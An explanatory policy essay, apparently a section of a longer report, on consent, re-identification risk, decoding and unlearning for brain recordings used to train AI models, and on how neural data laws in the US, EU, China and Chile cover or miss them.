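The personal tables come closer to describing individuals. For the brain's surface, each contains 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 24 million. The weights specify how strongly each point on that person's cortex responds to features the model computes in nearly the same way for everyone. A table could show that someone's response to faces is unusually strong or occurs a few millimetres from the usual place, but not whose face the person was thinking about or why it mattered to them.

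Recording one person for much longer would improve the table and the predictions, but it would not turn the model into an emulation. If a volunteer spent 140 hours in an fMRI scanner that took a reading from every cubic millimetre of the brain each second, it would collect about 6 × 10¹¹ readings, or roughly one for every 165 synapses. Each reading would average tens of thousands of neurons, and successive readings would overlap because blood flow changes slowly. The dataset would therefore miss most of the differences between one person's synapses and another's.

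With hundreds of hours of recordings of one volunteer's brain activity, choices and conversation, a team could still train a model to predict what would hold that person's attention or upset them, and perhaps to answer questions in their manner. The model would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and would probably make up memories where the recordings had gaps. But it could be wrong about the volunteer's childhood and right about what frightens them, so the volunteer would risk much more by consenting than any of the 720 people whose recordings were used for TRIBE v2.

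## Consent and privacy in collecting brain recordings

A volunteer's risk depends largely on where the recordings go after the last session, and people the volunteer has never met make most of those decisions. A hypothetical volunteer, Ana, spends ten hours in an fMRI scanner listening to stories for a university study of language. She reads a consent form that an ethics board has approved, asks some questions and signs. For now the laboratory has the only copy of her recordings and can delete them if she changes her mind.

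A year later the laboratory uploads the data to an open archive under a code number. A company's researchers download it and combine it with recordings from other studies, and the company trains a model and publishes the weights. Combining datasets in this way is ordinary practice. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Meta's AI laboratory, used seven public datasets and two of the team's own, covering 723 people.

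| Step | Who decides | What Ana knows | What she can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent form | Ana, on terms an ethics board has approved | the task, the risks and who runs the study | everything, because the laboratory can delete its files |
| Open dataset | the researchers who upload it | that strangers may use the data, if the form mentioned it | future downloads, if the archive removes her file |
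| Pooled training set | the model's developer | usually nothing | her place in the next version, if she finds out and the developer agrees |
| Released weights | the developer, then anyone who downloads them | usually nothing | almost nothing |

### What the form permits

The narrowest arrangement is study-specific consent, in which Ana agrees to one project and the team does not share her data. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* describes this as typical. The arrangement protects her well but blocks uses she might have welcomed. *FAIR human neuroscientific data sharing to advance AI driven research and applications* cites a survey in which 41% of functional neuroimaging researchers had not shared their data because their consent forms did not allow it.

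Broad consent removes that obstacle. *The Open Brain Consent* (Bannier, Barker and colleagues, 2021) presents model consent forms, now available in ten languages. Under its *Ultimate consent form*, Ana would let anyone download her data and let future projects use it to study any topic. The form calls her data "a free and generous gift" that might lead to new drugs or other commercial products, and she would get no share of the profits. If she withdrew, the team would delete whatever it had not yet deposited, but data already shared "cannot be destroyed, withdrawn or recalled". If she refused these terms, she could not take part in the study.

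The form is clear about withdrawal, but the last condition is hard to defend. Someone who wants to help with a language study may have good reasons for not wanting her recordings on the internet. Baycrest's *Template data sharing wording* (2026), from the ethics board of a Toronto research hospital, recommends asking about sharing separately and requiring it for participation only in rare cases. A study whose whole purpose is to build a public dataset would be a reasonable exception.

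It is less clear whether the Open Brain Consent wording covers commercial AI training. It gives access to the general public, which includes companies. But it describes research that might eventually lead to products, and a company that trains a product directly on Ana's scans isn't doing that research first. The form never mentions AI. Ana may expect her scans to help develop a drug for people who have lost their speech, rather than a program that picks the advertisement her brain would respond to most strongly.

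Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, explain why old consent forms fit these models badly. Until recently, researchers needed labelled recordings to train a model, so seizure data mostly ended up in tools for detecting seizures. A brain foundation model learns by predicting hidden stretches of unlabelled recordings, so almost any dataset can serve almost any purpose. Hanley and colleagues' main example is an archive from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, with recordings from more than 14,000 patients, which they date to the early 2000s. Emotiv, which sells headsets for wellness and market research, has trained a model on that archive and its own data.

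Hanley and colleagues want new consent forms to name general-purpose models and commercial uses. For pooled data, they suggest that developers follow the strictest terms attached to any of the datasets. One restrictive dataset could then limit an entire model, so developers would probably leave such datasets out, as those volunteers had asked. Consent to research should not count as consent to commercial training unless the form says so, and one added sentence would be enough to make this clear to new volunteers.

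Dynamic consent goes further by giving Ana an online account through which the archive would ask her about each new kind of use, and she could change her answers at any time. This solves the problem that nobody can describe future uses in advance, but it works only while somebody controls access to the data. Once strangers have downloaded her files, the archive can't pass on a change of mind. Open Brain Consent's alternative version partly solves this by making some data public and having a committee of experts review each request for the rest. An archive could combine the two by having the committee screen requests and asking volunteers about unfamiliar uses. Many volunteers would eventually stop answering, so silence should count as a refusal of commercial use.

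### Recognising a person from a scan

Consent forms usually promise to replace the volunteer's name with a code. How well this hides her depends on the type of recording.

A structural MRI scan, which shows anatomy rather than activity, usually includes the face. For *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025), Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues scanned and photographed 182 people from a study of ageing at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They turned the scans into pictures of faces and compared these with the photographs. Free software ranked the right person first in up to 59% of cases, and commercial systems did so in 92% to 98%.

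These figures overstate the everyday risk, because every scan had a matching photograph in a small pool. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that it is much harder to start with an unknown person's scan and search the whole population for a match. Laboratories can also remove the face from the images before sharing them. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, simulated attempts to identify people from scans with the face removed. The software found the right person 9.6% of the time among 157 candidates, 0.8% among 6,500 and 0.03% among 865,000.

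A scan with the face removed can still identify someone, because the brain is distinctive too. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) used five existing AI models to convert each scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, then searched the other scans in the dataset for the most similar embedding. With the model whose embeddings were easiest to match, the closest match came from the same person more than 90% of the time in a dataset of 150 people. The best result in another dataset, of 69 people, was 99%. The models had not been trained to recognise individuals. Publishing embeddings instead of scans therefore does not make volunteers anonymous.

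People can also be identified from their EEG recordings. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used two public datasets in which 9 and 54 people had imagined moving parts of their bodies. They trained classifiers on one session and tested them on another. The best classifier identified the person from a single trial 90.8% of the time in both datasets, compared with 11% and 2% by chance. When the researchers pooled all the trials in a session, they identified all 9 people in the first dataset and 90.7% of those in the second.

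Muhaimin and Nagarajan also hid much of this signature by mathematically transforming each person's signals to resemble the group's. This reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 15.6% and 9.9%, and lowered the accuracy of decoding the imagined movements by 7.0 and 2.1 percentage points. The protection is good, but they tested it against only five kinds of attack.

These results show that a computer can match two recordings of one person, which is different from finding out the person's name. This distinction is central to *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026), in which a panel of imaging researchers rated 34 types of data. They classed only one as identifiable, raw structural scans with the face intact. They classed 20 as distinctive, including raw fMRI and EEG, and 13 as low-likelihood. They reason that a distinctive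 brain pattern is of little use to an attacker who has no database of named brains to compare it with.

The reasoning is sound, but only four experts took part in the discussion that settled the EEG and fMRI ratings. Four members of the panel also helped to write *The Open Brain Consent*, so the group may lean towards sharing. More importantly, the conclusion could become outdated. A headset company with a million customer accounts would own a database of named brain recordings, and could use it to search an open archive for its customers. Hanley and colleagues ask whether a company could learn this way that a customer had taken part in an epilepsy study. Nobody appears to have done this, and noisy headset signals would make the matching harder than it is between two laboratory sessions.

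### What a recording reveals about health

An attacker can infer things about Ana without knowing her name. Bajar and colleagues also predicted people's recorded sex from the embeddings, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) of 90.9% in one dataset and 95.5% in the other. This matters little in practice because research datasets usually list each volunteer's sex.

Inferences about health are more sensitive. Hanley and colleagues describe BrainWave, a model trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings, which needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. After its developers adapted it to detect seizures at a Czech hospital, it also detected them at the Mayo Clinic, which had different equipment and patients. This is good evidence that such inferences carry over from one clinic to another, but much weaker evidence that they carry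 over to headsets worn at home, where jaw movements can obscure the signal.

An unreliable inference can be harmful too. Hanley and colleagues mention an EEG test for Parkinson's disease that was 81% accurate for men but only 64% for women. Suppose 1% of a company's staff had a disease, and the employer used a test that was right 80% of the time, both for people with the disease and for people without it. Of every 1,000 employees, the test would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 198. About 4% of the flagged employees would have the disease, but all of them might lose a promotion.

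*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) tested what an attacker could learn from the embeddings of three EEG foundation models. The attack could not reconstruct the original recordings, but it could recover how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies, even for people whose data was not used to build it. The usual defences, such as adding random noise, either failed to stop this or made the embeddings much less useful. These features are not diagnoses, but someone with suitable medical data could try to build a diagnostic tool from them.

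### Whether decoders still need cooperation

The most reassuring finding for volunteers has been that nobody can read a person's brain against their will. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, note that an earlier language decoder needed the person's cooperation to train and to use it. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* lists ways an unwilling person can interfere, including small muscle movements, which ruin the data, and thinking about something else, which is harder to detect.

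The long training a decoder needs on a person's own brain recordings has been a strong safeguard, but it is weakening. In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), the right answer was among the decoder's ten best guesses 27% of the time for people with 13.5 hours of training data, but only 6% for those with about four. Tang and Huth trained decoders on ten hours of recordings from each of two people, then transferred them to a third using 70 minutes of that person's responses to silent films. The transferred decoder scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance at recovering the meaning of a story, against 15.3 for one trained on ten hours of the person's own data. The experiment had only three participants. The third person still had to cooperate, but someone who agreed to watch silent films might not realise that the recordings could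 help to decode language.

Decoders of what people see have gone further. In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) transferred a decoder between people who had not viewed the same images, and it kept most of its accuracy. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) pooled eight datasets and could pick out what people had been looking at even when the training data included nobody from their dataset. Other decoders still need data from each new person. The language decoder in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) learns a separate mapping for every participant.

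A decoder may no longer need the person's help with training, but it still needs usable recordings. No one can scan a person secretly with fMRI, and people can refuse to lie still or pay attention. This does not protect volunteers whose recordings are already public, because they cooperated years ago and anyone can run a new decoder on the old files. For most of them the loss of privacy is small, since the decoder would mainly reveal which story the experimenters played. Recordings of people resting or talking freely are more revealing, and archives should be more careful with them.

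### Withdrawing from a trained model

If a participant withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on her brain recordings, deleting her file does not change the model's weights. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) describes two remedies. The surest is to discard the model and train a new one without her data, which is slow when the dataset is large. Machine unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on her data.

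The natural way to test unlearning is to compare the result with a model retrained without the removed data, but retraining makes unlearning unnecessary. Researchers therefore test the methods on small cases and hope they also work on larger ones. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) uses this comparison to study removing individual people's data from a model that estimates how engaged they look in video clips. No one appears to have published a test of removing one volunteer's data from a large brain foundation model.

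Retraining seems practical for some brain models because they are small. TRIBE v2 learned from about 1% as many hours of recordings as BrainWave. Meta's team could delete a volunteer's personal table of weights immediately and retrain the shared part without that person's data. The team would have a reason to resist, since each of the four most recorded volunteers supplied about 15% of the hours. A developer could handle withdrawals in batches by retraining every few months and publishing the date. These steps would not affect copies of the old weights that other people have already downloaded.

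Ana would also struggle to check whether a company had used her data. The usual method, membership inference, looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular recording. When Tai tried this on classifiers built on top of the EEG models, it scored between 0.50 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This helps protect Ana's privacy, because an outsider can't easily discover that she took part, but it also makes her participation hard for her to prove. Pooling all of one person's recordings may work better. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) takes that approach with models trained on heart recordings. Developers should publish lists of the datasets they use, so that volunteers don't have to rely on such tests.

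Even perfect unlearning would solve only part of the problem. Bajar and colleagues matched people whose scans were not used to train the models. If Ana's recordings stay in the open archive, anyone can analyse them with a model that was never trained on them. Removing the recordings from the archive would therefore protect her privacy more than removing their influence from the weights.

### Patients who depend on an implant

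Someone who speaks or moves a cursor through a brain implant cannot easily withdraw from data collection, because the company needs their recordings to make the device work. The same recordings are valuable for training AI models, and Hanley and colleagues report that at least one implant company has announced its own brain foundation model. If a company asks for permission to operate the device and to train models in one form, a patient who objects to the training has to give up the device, which is hardly a free choice. The company should ask for each permission separately and guarantee that the device will work equally well if the patient refuses the training.

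These patients also stand to lose more by withdrawing. If the company deletes everything it has recorded, it may have to delete the patient's personal decoder too, which would take away their means of speaking. Patients should be able to withdraw their recordings from the company's research and keep the decoder. They also need a copy of the decoder that another firm could maintain, in case the company fails. The risk of losing the device is growing as implants move out of the laboratory. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews their spread into long-term home use, and the harms it lists from published studies include the loss of functions that participants may depend on.

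Tu also notes that patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, which undermines anonymity. Pernet and colleagues' panel rated the risk of re-identification from implanted-electrode recordings as fairly low, but most people recorded this way are epilepsy patients, of whom there are many. A man in a five-person trial who had been written about in his local newspaper would be easy to identify from his age and diagnosis alone.

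Implant patients have a strong reason to share their data, because pooled recordings could spare the next patient many hours of calibration. They have also begun to set out their own terms in the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), which trial participants developed with academic researchers. It makes recommendations in 13 areas, including informed consent, compensation, brain data privacy and care after a trial ends. The coalition calls it a first step towards a code of practice. Companies would do well to adopt such a code before they recruit, because patients have much less bargaining power after surgery.

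The choice of decoder affects privacy too. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* distinguishes decoders that read the brain's commands to the mouth and throat from those that read meaning. The commands are weak unless the person is deliberately trying to speak, so a decoder that reads them is unlikely to pick up private thoughts. Patients who can use either kind should learn of this difference before choosing.

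### People who buy headsets

Headset users usually consent by accepting terms of service that no ethics board has reviewed. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an American advocacy group, reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. It found that 29 appeared to have access to their users' neural data, with no meaningful limits on that access. Companies may have changed their policies since then.

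Hanley and colleagues gave a similar account in 2026, though they did not count policies again. Many companies reserve broad rights to share combined data with third parties after removing names. Some may keep a user's data after the user deletes their account, even though deleting stored data is supposed to be the easy part of withdrawal. Hanley and colleagues also expect a market in which companies collect brain recordings mainly to license them to AI developers.

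Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) covers a report by the UN Secretary-General, which warns that signals from a gaming or wellness headset could one day become evidence in court. Because these devices are noisy, such evidence could mislead a court as well as violate the user's privacy. A headset that processed recordings on the user's phone and sent nothing to the company by default would prevent most of these problems. It would also deprive the company of training data, so few companies are likely to offer one unless customers or regulators insist.

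### The case for looser rules

Many researchers think that worries about brain data are exaggerated. A phone records where its owner sleeps, whom they call and what they search for. A genome lasts for life, reveals things about relatives and can be compared with named samples in genealogy databases. An fMRI recording of someone listening to a podcast discloses far less than either. Pernet and colleagues argue that sharing brain images with the faces removed is in theory no riskier than the tracking of clicks and typing rhythms that companies already use to target advertisements.

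Strict consent requirements also prevent some useful research. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis of one data-sharing initiative that found 913 publications based on its data and estimated that collecting the data afresh would have cost between $0.89 billion and $1.71 billion. If each project had needed new permission from every volunteer, many would never have started. Patients with rare diseases would have been among those who lost out, because no single hospital sees enough of them to study.

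The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) proposes regulating what people do with brain data, so that basic research can continue. This works well for employers, insurers and advertisers, whom a regulator can identify and punish. It works less well for open archives, because nobody knows who has downloaded the files. It also misses wrongs that don't involve a loss of privacy. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and later learned that scientists had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. They had reason to object even if nobody could identify them.

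The comparison with phones is persuasive for the typical volunteer, who spends a few hours in a scanner. Broad consent with a separate question about commercial AI seems enough for that person, and laboratories could publish group averages and other low-risk summaries without restriction. The comparison is weaker for someone who gives 140 hours, as volunteers for Stanford's Digital Brain Project may do, because a team could build a personal model from that much data. Stanford has not ruled out public access, but it should choose controlled access for the individual recordings. Waiting a few weeks for a committee's approval is a small delay in a five-year project, and controlled access would leave volunteers some chance to change their minds.

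## What neural data laws cover and leave out

Chile was the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. An October 2021 amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a physician and then-senator, championed the change. He later bought a wireless EEG headset from Emotiv, and his dispute with the company led to the first major ruling on brain data.

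José Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who contributed to a legal brief on Girardi's side, describes the case in The Transmitter. Girardi had chosen Emotiv's free licence, but only customers who bought the "Pro" licence could see their own recordings. Other customers' recordings stayed in the company's cloud, even after they deleted their accounts. The privacy policy let Emotiv share the recordings with third parties for purposes Girardi had not specifically approved.

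Emotiv replied that the plaintiff had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that research on a person's brain data requires their express consent and that accepting a product's terms is not enough. It ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The court reached this decision without a statutory definition of neural data. But Chilean rulings bind only the parties, and the plaintiff was the amendment's best-known advocate, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would fare.

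### How American states define neural data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so individual states have passed their own laws on neural data. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing note for Vermont's legislature, explains that most of these states define neural data and add it to the "sensitive data" in an existing consumer privacy act. Laws of this kind are in force in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Delaware's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Vermont's a year later.

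| Law | Nervous system covered | Data inferred from other sources | Main limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | central and peripheral | no express exclusion | arguably covers only data used for identification | August 2024 |
| California SB 1223 | central and peripheral | excluded | consumers can limit use, but companies need no prior consent | January 2025 |
| Montana SB 163 | central and peripheral | excludes "nonneural information" | amends a law written for genetic testing companies | October 2025 |
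| Connecticut SB 1295 | central only | no express exclusion | requires consent | July 2026 |
| California AB 1883 | central and peripheral | excluded | covers only employers' AI surveillance tools | January 2027 |
| Vermont S.71 | central only | no express exclusion | requires consent and a related purpose | January 2028 |

Connecticut's neural data law covers only the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord. California's also covers the peripheral nervous system, the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body, so a wristband that picks up the signals motor nerves send to the hand would probably collect neural data there but not in Connecticut. Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral system. But nerves control nearly everything the body does, so a loose definition that includes this system could cover heart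 monitors and even keyboards. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares the states' attempts to find the right breadth. California excludes anything a company has "inferred from nonneural information", and Montana excludes physical after-effects of nerve activity, such as breathing rate.

These exclusions keep the laws workable, but they also mean that a phone app can guess its user's mood from typing speed without using anything the laws count as neural data. Solove thinks this defeats the laws' larger purpose, because so much about mental life can now be worked out from ordinary data that no definition of neural data would keep the mind private.

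Colorado's law has a different weakness. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) treats neural data as a type of "biological data", a category that covers only data someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". Read literally, this definition leaves out recordings from a meditation app that estimates its customers' stress but never uses their brain signals to identify them. The act's opening findings list neural data separately, without this condition, which suggests that legislators wanted broader protection. A court would probably give more weight to the definition. Even so, a company that inferred a mental health condition from the recordings would still be handling another kind of sensitive data.

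### Consent, AI training and enforcement

Vermont's law goes furthest towards answering whether a headset company may train AI models on its customers' neural data. According to *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, a company needs a customer's specific agreement, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Even then, it may process neural data only as "reasonably necessary" for the purposes it collected the data for. Selling the data also requires consent.

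Cooley thinks there is a credible argument that a company with a focus-training app could use its customers' recordings to improve that app's own model. Training another company's model or licensing the recordings to drug researchers would normally fall outside the original purpose. A company might try to avoid this limit by naming AI training as one of its purposes from the start, but the act does not settle whether that would work. A brain foundation model is especially hard to judge because it has no single purpose. If a company could satisfy the rule by writing "general AI development" into its privacy notice, the rule would restrict very little.

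The act also lets companies de-identify recordings and then use them for other purposes. It sets standards for de-identification, but computers can match unlabelled EEG recordings of the same person, so removing names may not be enough. The attorney general must issue guidance, which should say whether a recording that can still be matched in this way counts as de-identified.

Coverage depends on a company's size as well as its conduct. Vermont's law will apply to any company that handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers, whatever its revenue, and Connecticut's has no minimum for sensitive data. Delaware's law, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, applies to companies with data on at least 10,000 consumers, or 5,000 if the company earns more than a fifth of its revenue from selling personal data. A headset start-up with 4,000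 users would have duties in Vermont but not in Delaware. Delaware is stricter about sales for the companies it covers. They may not sell sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for a product the consumer asked for, and they must keep a record of the consumer's consent for five years.

Customers can do little themselves if a company breaks these rules. Only the attorney general can enforce Vermont's act, and until the middle of 2029 a company that can fix a violation gets 60 days to do so before the state may sue. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that bills in Illinois would let individuals sue. Illinois already lets them sue over biometric data, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million under that law over its use of facial recognition. Private lawsuits can be excessive, but a state office with a small budget is unlikely to pursue many headset makers.

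California's newest neural data law, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or to recognise or predict a worker's emotional state (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI in the workplace, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A violation can cost an employer $500, which would matter little to a large company unless there were many violations. The act also allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but the clause is so awkwardly worded that an employer could argue it permits headbands that detect drowsiness in lorry drivers.

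### Federal rules on research and health

Most of these state laws exempt health records and research that other rules already govern. The main US research rule, the Common Rule, covers studies that federal agencies fund or conduct. It requires review by an ethics board and, usually, informed consent. If a study collects identifiable data, the consent form must tell volunteers whether the team might remove identifying details and use the data in later research without asking again. If a study uses tissue, the form must also say whether the research might include sequencing their whole genome. The rule does not require a similar warning for patients who give brain tissue that researchers might use to map a connectome, the connections between neurons.

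HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, most other healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that process data for them. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* notes that companies collect most consumer neural data outside healthcare, where HIPAA does not apply. In a medical trial, the hospital that implants electrodes has to follow HIPAA, but the device company sponsoring the trial often does not. Once the patient authorises the hospital to send recordings to the company, those recordings can lose HIPAA protection while remaining exempt from state privacy law as research data, leaving the patient protected mainly by the consent form.

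The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers some of what neural data laws leave out by pursuing unfair or deceptive business practices. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the agency cannot regulate medical devices directly and must build each case separately. Its remedies can still be severe. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos, and it could presumably demand the same of a company that trained a model on deceptively obtained brain recordings.

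Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would order the FTC to study neural data and related data, such as eye movements and heart rate, and to recommend rules. It would not give anyone new rights, and Congress has not passed it. EPIC, an American privacy group, warns that another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would override state privacy laws such as Delaware's and prevent states from strengthening them as technology changes.

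### Europe and China

The European Union has no special category for neural data. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, with extra protection for data that reveals someone's health or that a company uses to identify them by their body. The regulation applies whether an instrument measured a brain's activity or its shape, so it covers brain scans that the American definitions leave out.

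EU data protection law restricts scientific research less than other uses and allows people to consent to broad areas of research. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data does not always count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people it came from. The same brain files could therefore be personal data for the archive that holds them but not for a company that downloads them.

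The EU's AI Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and subliminal manipulation, according to the Government of Spain. The workplace ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It applies to systems that use bodily data, so it should cover a brain-sensing headband as well as a camera. Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter of 2021 includes protections for the mind. In 2025, the region of Cantabria introduced what the Spanish government calls the first European legislative proposal to protect neurodata explicitly.

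China combines a general privacy law with research guidelines. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires separate consent for processing sensitive information, including biometric and medical data. In February 2024 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a machine. Under the guidelines, which carry no penalties of their own, researchers should obtain informed consent, protect privacy and give priority to restoring lost functions over enhancing healthy people. A year later, seven government departments published a plan to build a globally competitive brain-computer interface industry by 2030, so the government is both promoting the technology and setting its ethical limits.

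### International guidance

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) describes it as a shared baseline for national reform, without enforceable prohibitions. The Recommendation calls on states to prevent coercive control, unlawful surveillance and manipulation, and warns that employees and customers may be in too weak a position to consent freely. It also relies heavily on informed consent, which the Stanford article sees as in tension with that warning. Asking for consent does not protect an employee who would lose their job for refusing to wear a brain-monitoring headband.

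The UN Secretary-General's report on neurotechnology in justice systems, which Global Issues covered in October 2026, recommends outright bans on coercive and abusive uses. A ban is the better approach where one side holds all the power, as in a police station.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took a wider view in a September 2026 statement. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that rules about individuals' data are too narrow for "neuro-AI infrastructures", the devices, data pipelines, models and business practices that together collect and interpret brain signals and act on people. A data law protects the people whose recordings trained a model, but not the people a company later uses the model on. For example, an advertiser could use a model like TRIBE v2 to tune a campaign to millions of people without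 holding neural data about any of them.

The statement acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and calls for governance in proportion to what systems can do now and could plausibly do later. Its breadth limits its use as a guide for lawmakers, because a regulator can check whether a company obtained consent much more easily than whether an entire infrastructure treats people well.

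### Six cases

The definitions look similar on paper, but they give very different results when applied to the things that laboratories and companies make from brains.

| Case | American neural data laws | Other American rules | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer headset | covered, with gaps between states | FTC, if the company is unfair or deceptive | GDPR, with extra protection for health data |
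| Implant trial | mostly exempt | research rules, and HIPAA while the hospital holds the data | GDPR and medical device rules |
| Weights trained on recordings | mostly not covered | FTC can order deletion in some cases | GDPR, if someone could extract personal data |
| Connectome from surgical tissue | not covered as neural data | research rules and HIPAA, while the patient is identifiable | GDPR, while the patient is alive and identifiable |
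| Dead person's preserved brain | not covered | anatomical gift law, and HIPAA for medical records | outside GDPR, though national laws on tissue apply |
| Running emulation | probably not covered | property and contract law | GDPR, for living people it remembers |

Model weights are a difficult case because they derive from neural data but are not a copy of it. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data itself, not to regulate the AI that uses it. A separate California amendment, in force since January 2025, goes a little further by recognizing that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. European data protection authorities take a similar view and consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model.

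Under that test, the shared weights of a model like TRIBE v2 would usually not be covered, since nobody could recover one volunteer's recordings from them. The personal tables of weights are different, because the team calculated each one from measurements of a single person's brain activity. They fit the wording of Connecticut's definition, "any information that is generated by measuring the activity" of someone's central nervous system, although no court appears to have considered the point. A company that holds such tables should treat them as neural data, even if it treats the rest of the model as ordinary software.

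A connectome falls outside these definitions because it records structure. The electron microscope that imaged H01 measured no activity, since the tissue was dead and full of resin. A lawyer could argue that the size of a synapse reflects its past activity, but measuring that size is not the same as measuring the activity itself. Colorado's broader category of biological data covers "neural properties, compositions, or activities", and composition plainly includes structure. However, the condition about identification removes most of this protection, because laboratories map connectomes to understand the brain, not to identify the person it came from.

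The same gap affects living volunteers. A volunteer may have a structural MRI scan and an fMRI recording in one visit. The structural scan is easier to trace to her, but only the fMRI recording measures activity. Other categories, such as biometric or health data, may protect the structural scan, but a law meant to protect the brain should not depend on that. Legislators could close the gap by defining neural data as information obtained by measuring the structure or activity of a nervous system. They would then need to exempt routine medical images, which HIPAA already covers.

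The operator of a running emulation can read the state of every simulated neuron at every step, which gives a complete record of its brain activity. But the definitions in American neural data laws refer to the nervous system of an "individual", "consumer" or "employee". A program without legal personhood is none of these, and the patient it came from is dead. The laws would probably not give the emulation standing to ask a court to stop its operator from reading its thoughts.

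People who knew the patient might have a stronger claim. An emulated father would remember his daughter's illnesses and the secrets she had told him. She is alive and identifiable, so in Europe a company that extracted those memories would be processing her personal data. The GDPR could protect her from the emulation's operator without protecting the emulation itself.

### Protection after death

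Privacy law mostly protects the living, and protections that extend past death can expire while a brain is still in storage. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual. HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death, but lets researchers use dead patients' records without authorisation if they need them solely for research on the dead. The GDPR does not cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. Denmark applies its data protection law for ten years after death. China lets close relatives exercise some of a dead person's rights over personal information, unless that person arranged otherwise.

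If a patient pays to have their brain stored for a century, the storage would outlast all these fixed periods. The longest of them, HIPAA's 50 years, would end halfway through that century, and it covers medical records held by healthcare organisations, not the brain. California restricts commercial use of a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years, but only if these had commercial value when the person died or gained it because of their death. This might help an actor's heirs stop a studio from using an emulation of the actor, but it would not help most families.

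Anatomical gift law covers the brain itself. Every American state has adopted some version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults donate their bodies or organs for transplantation, therapy, research or education. Under the 2006 version, a donor may limit the gift to particular purposes, and relatives generally cannot revoke it after the donor's death. If the deceased made no decision, the act lists who may decide, starting with anyone the deceased had appointed to make medical decisions.

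For someone who has died, this protection is stronger than anything in the neural data laws. A donor could write that a brain bank may study their brain but may not use it to build a working emulation, and nobody would have to decide whether a preserved brain contains "data" to enforce that condition. The limit is harder to police than to write, however, because the act shields anyone who tries in good faith to follow it from liability, and its ban on selling body parts covers only transplantation and therapy, not research.

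Gift law also covers only the tissue, not the information scientists extract from it. After destructive scanning no brain is left to return, and the act has no rules about who may copy the images, train a model on them or run them as software. Old property cases offer donors little help. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, whose doctor had turned his diseased spleen into a valuable cell line without telling him, did not own the removed cells, though he could sue the doctor for failing to inform him.

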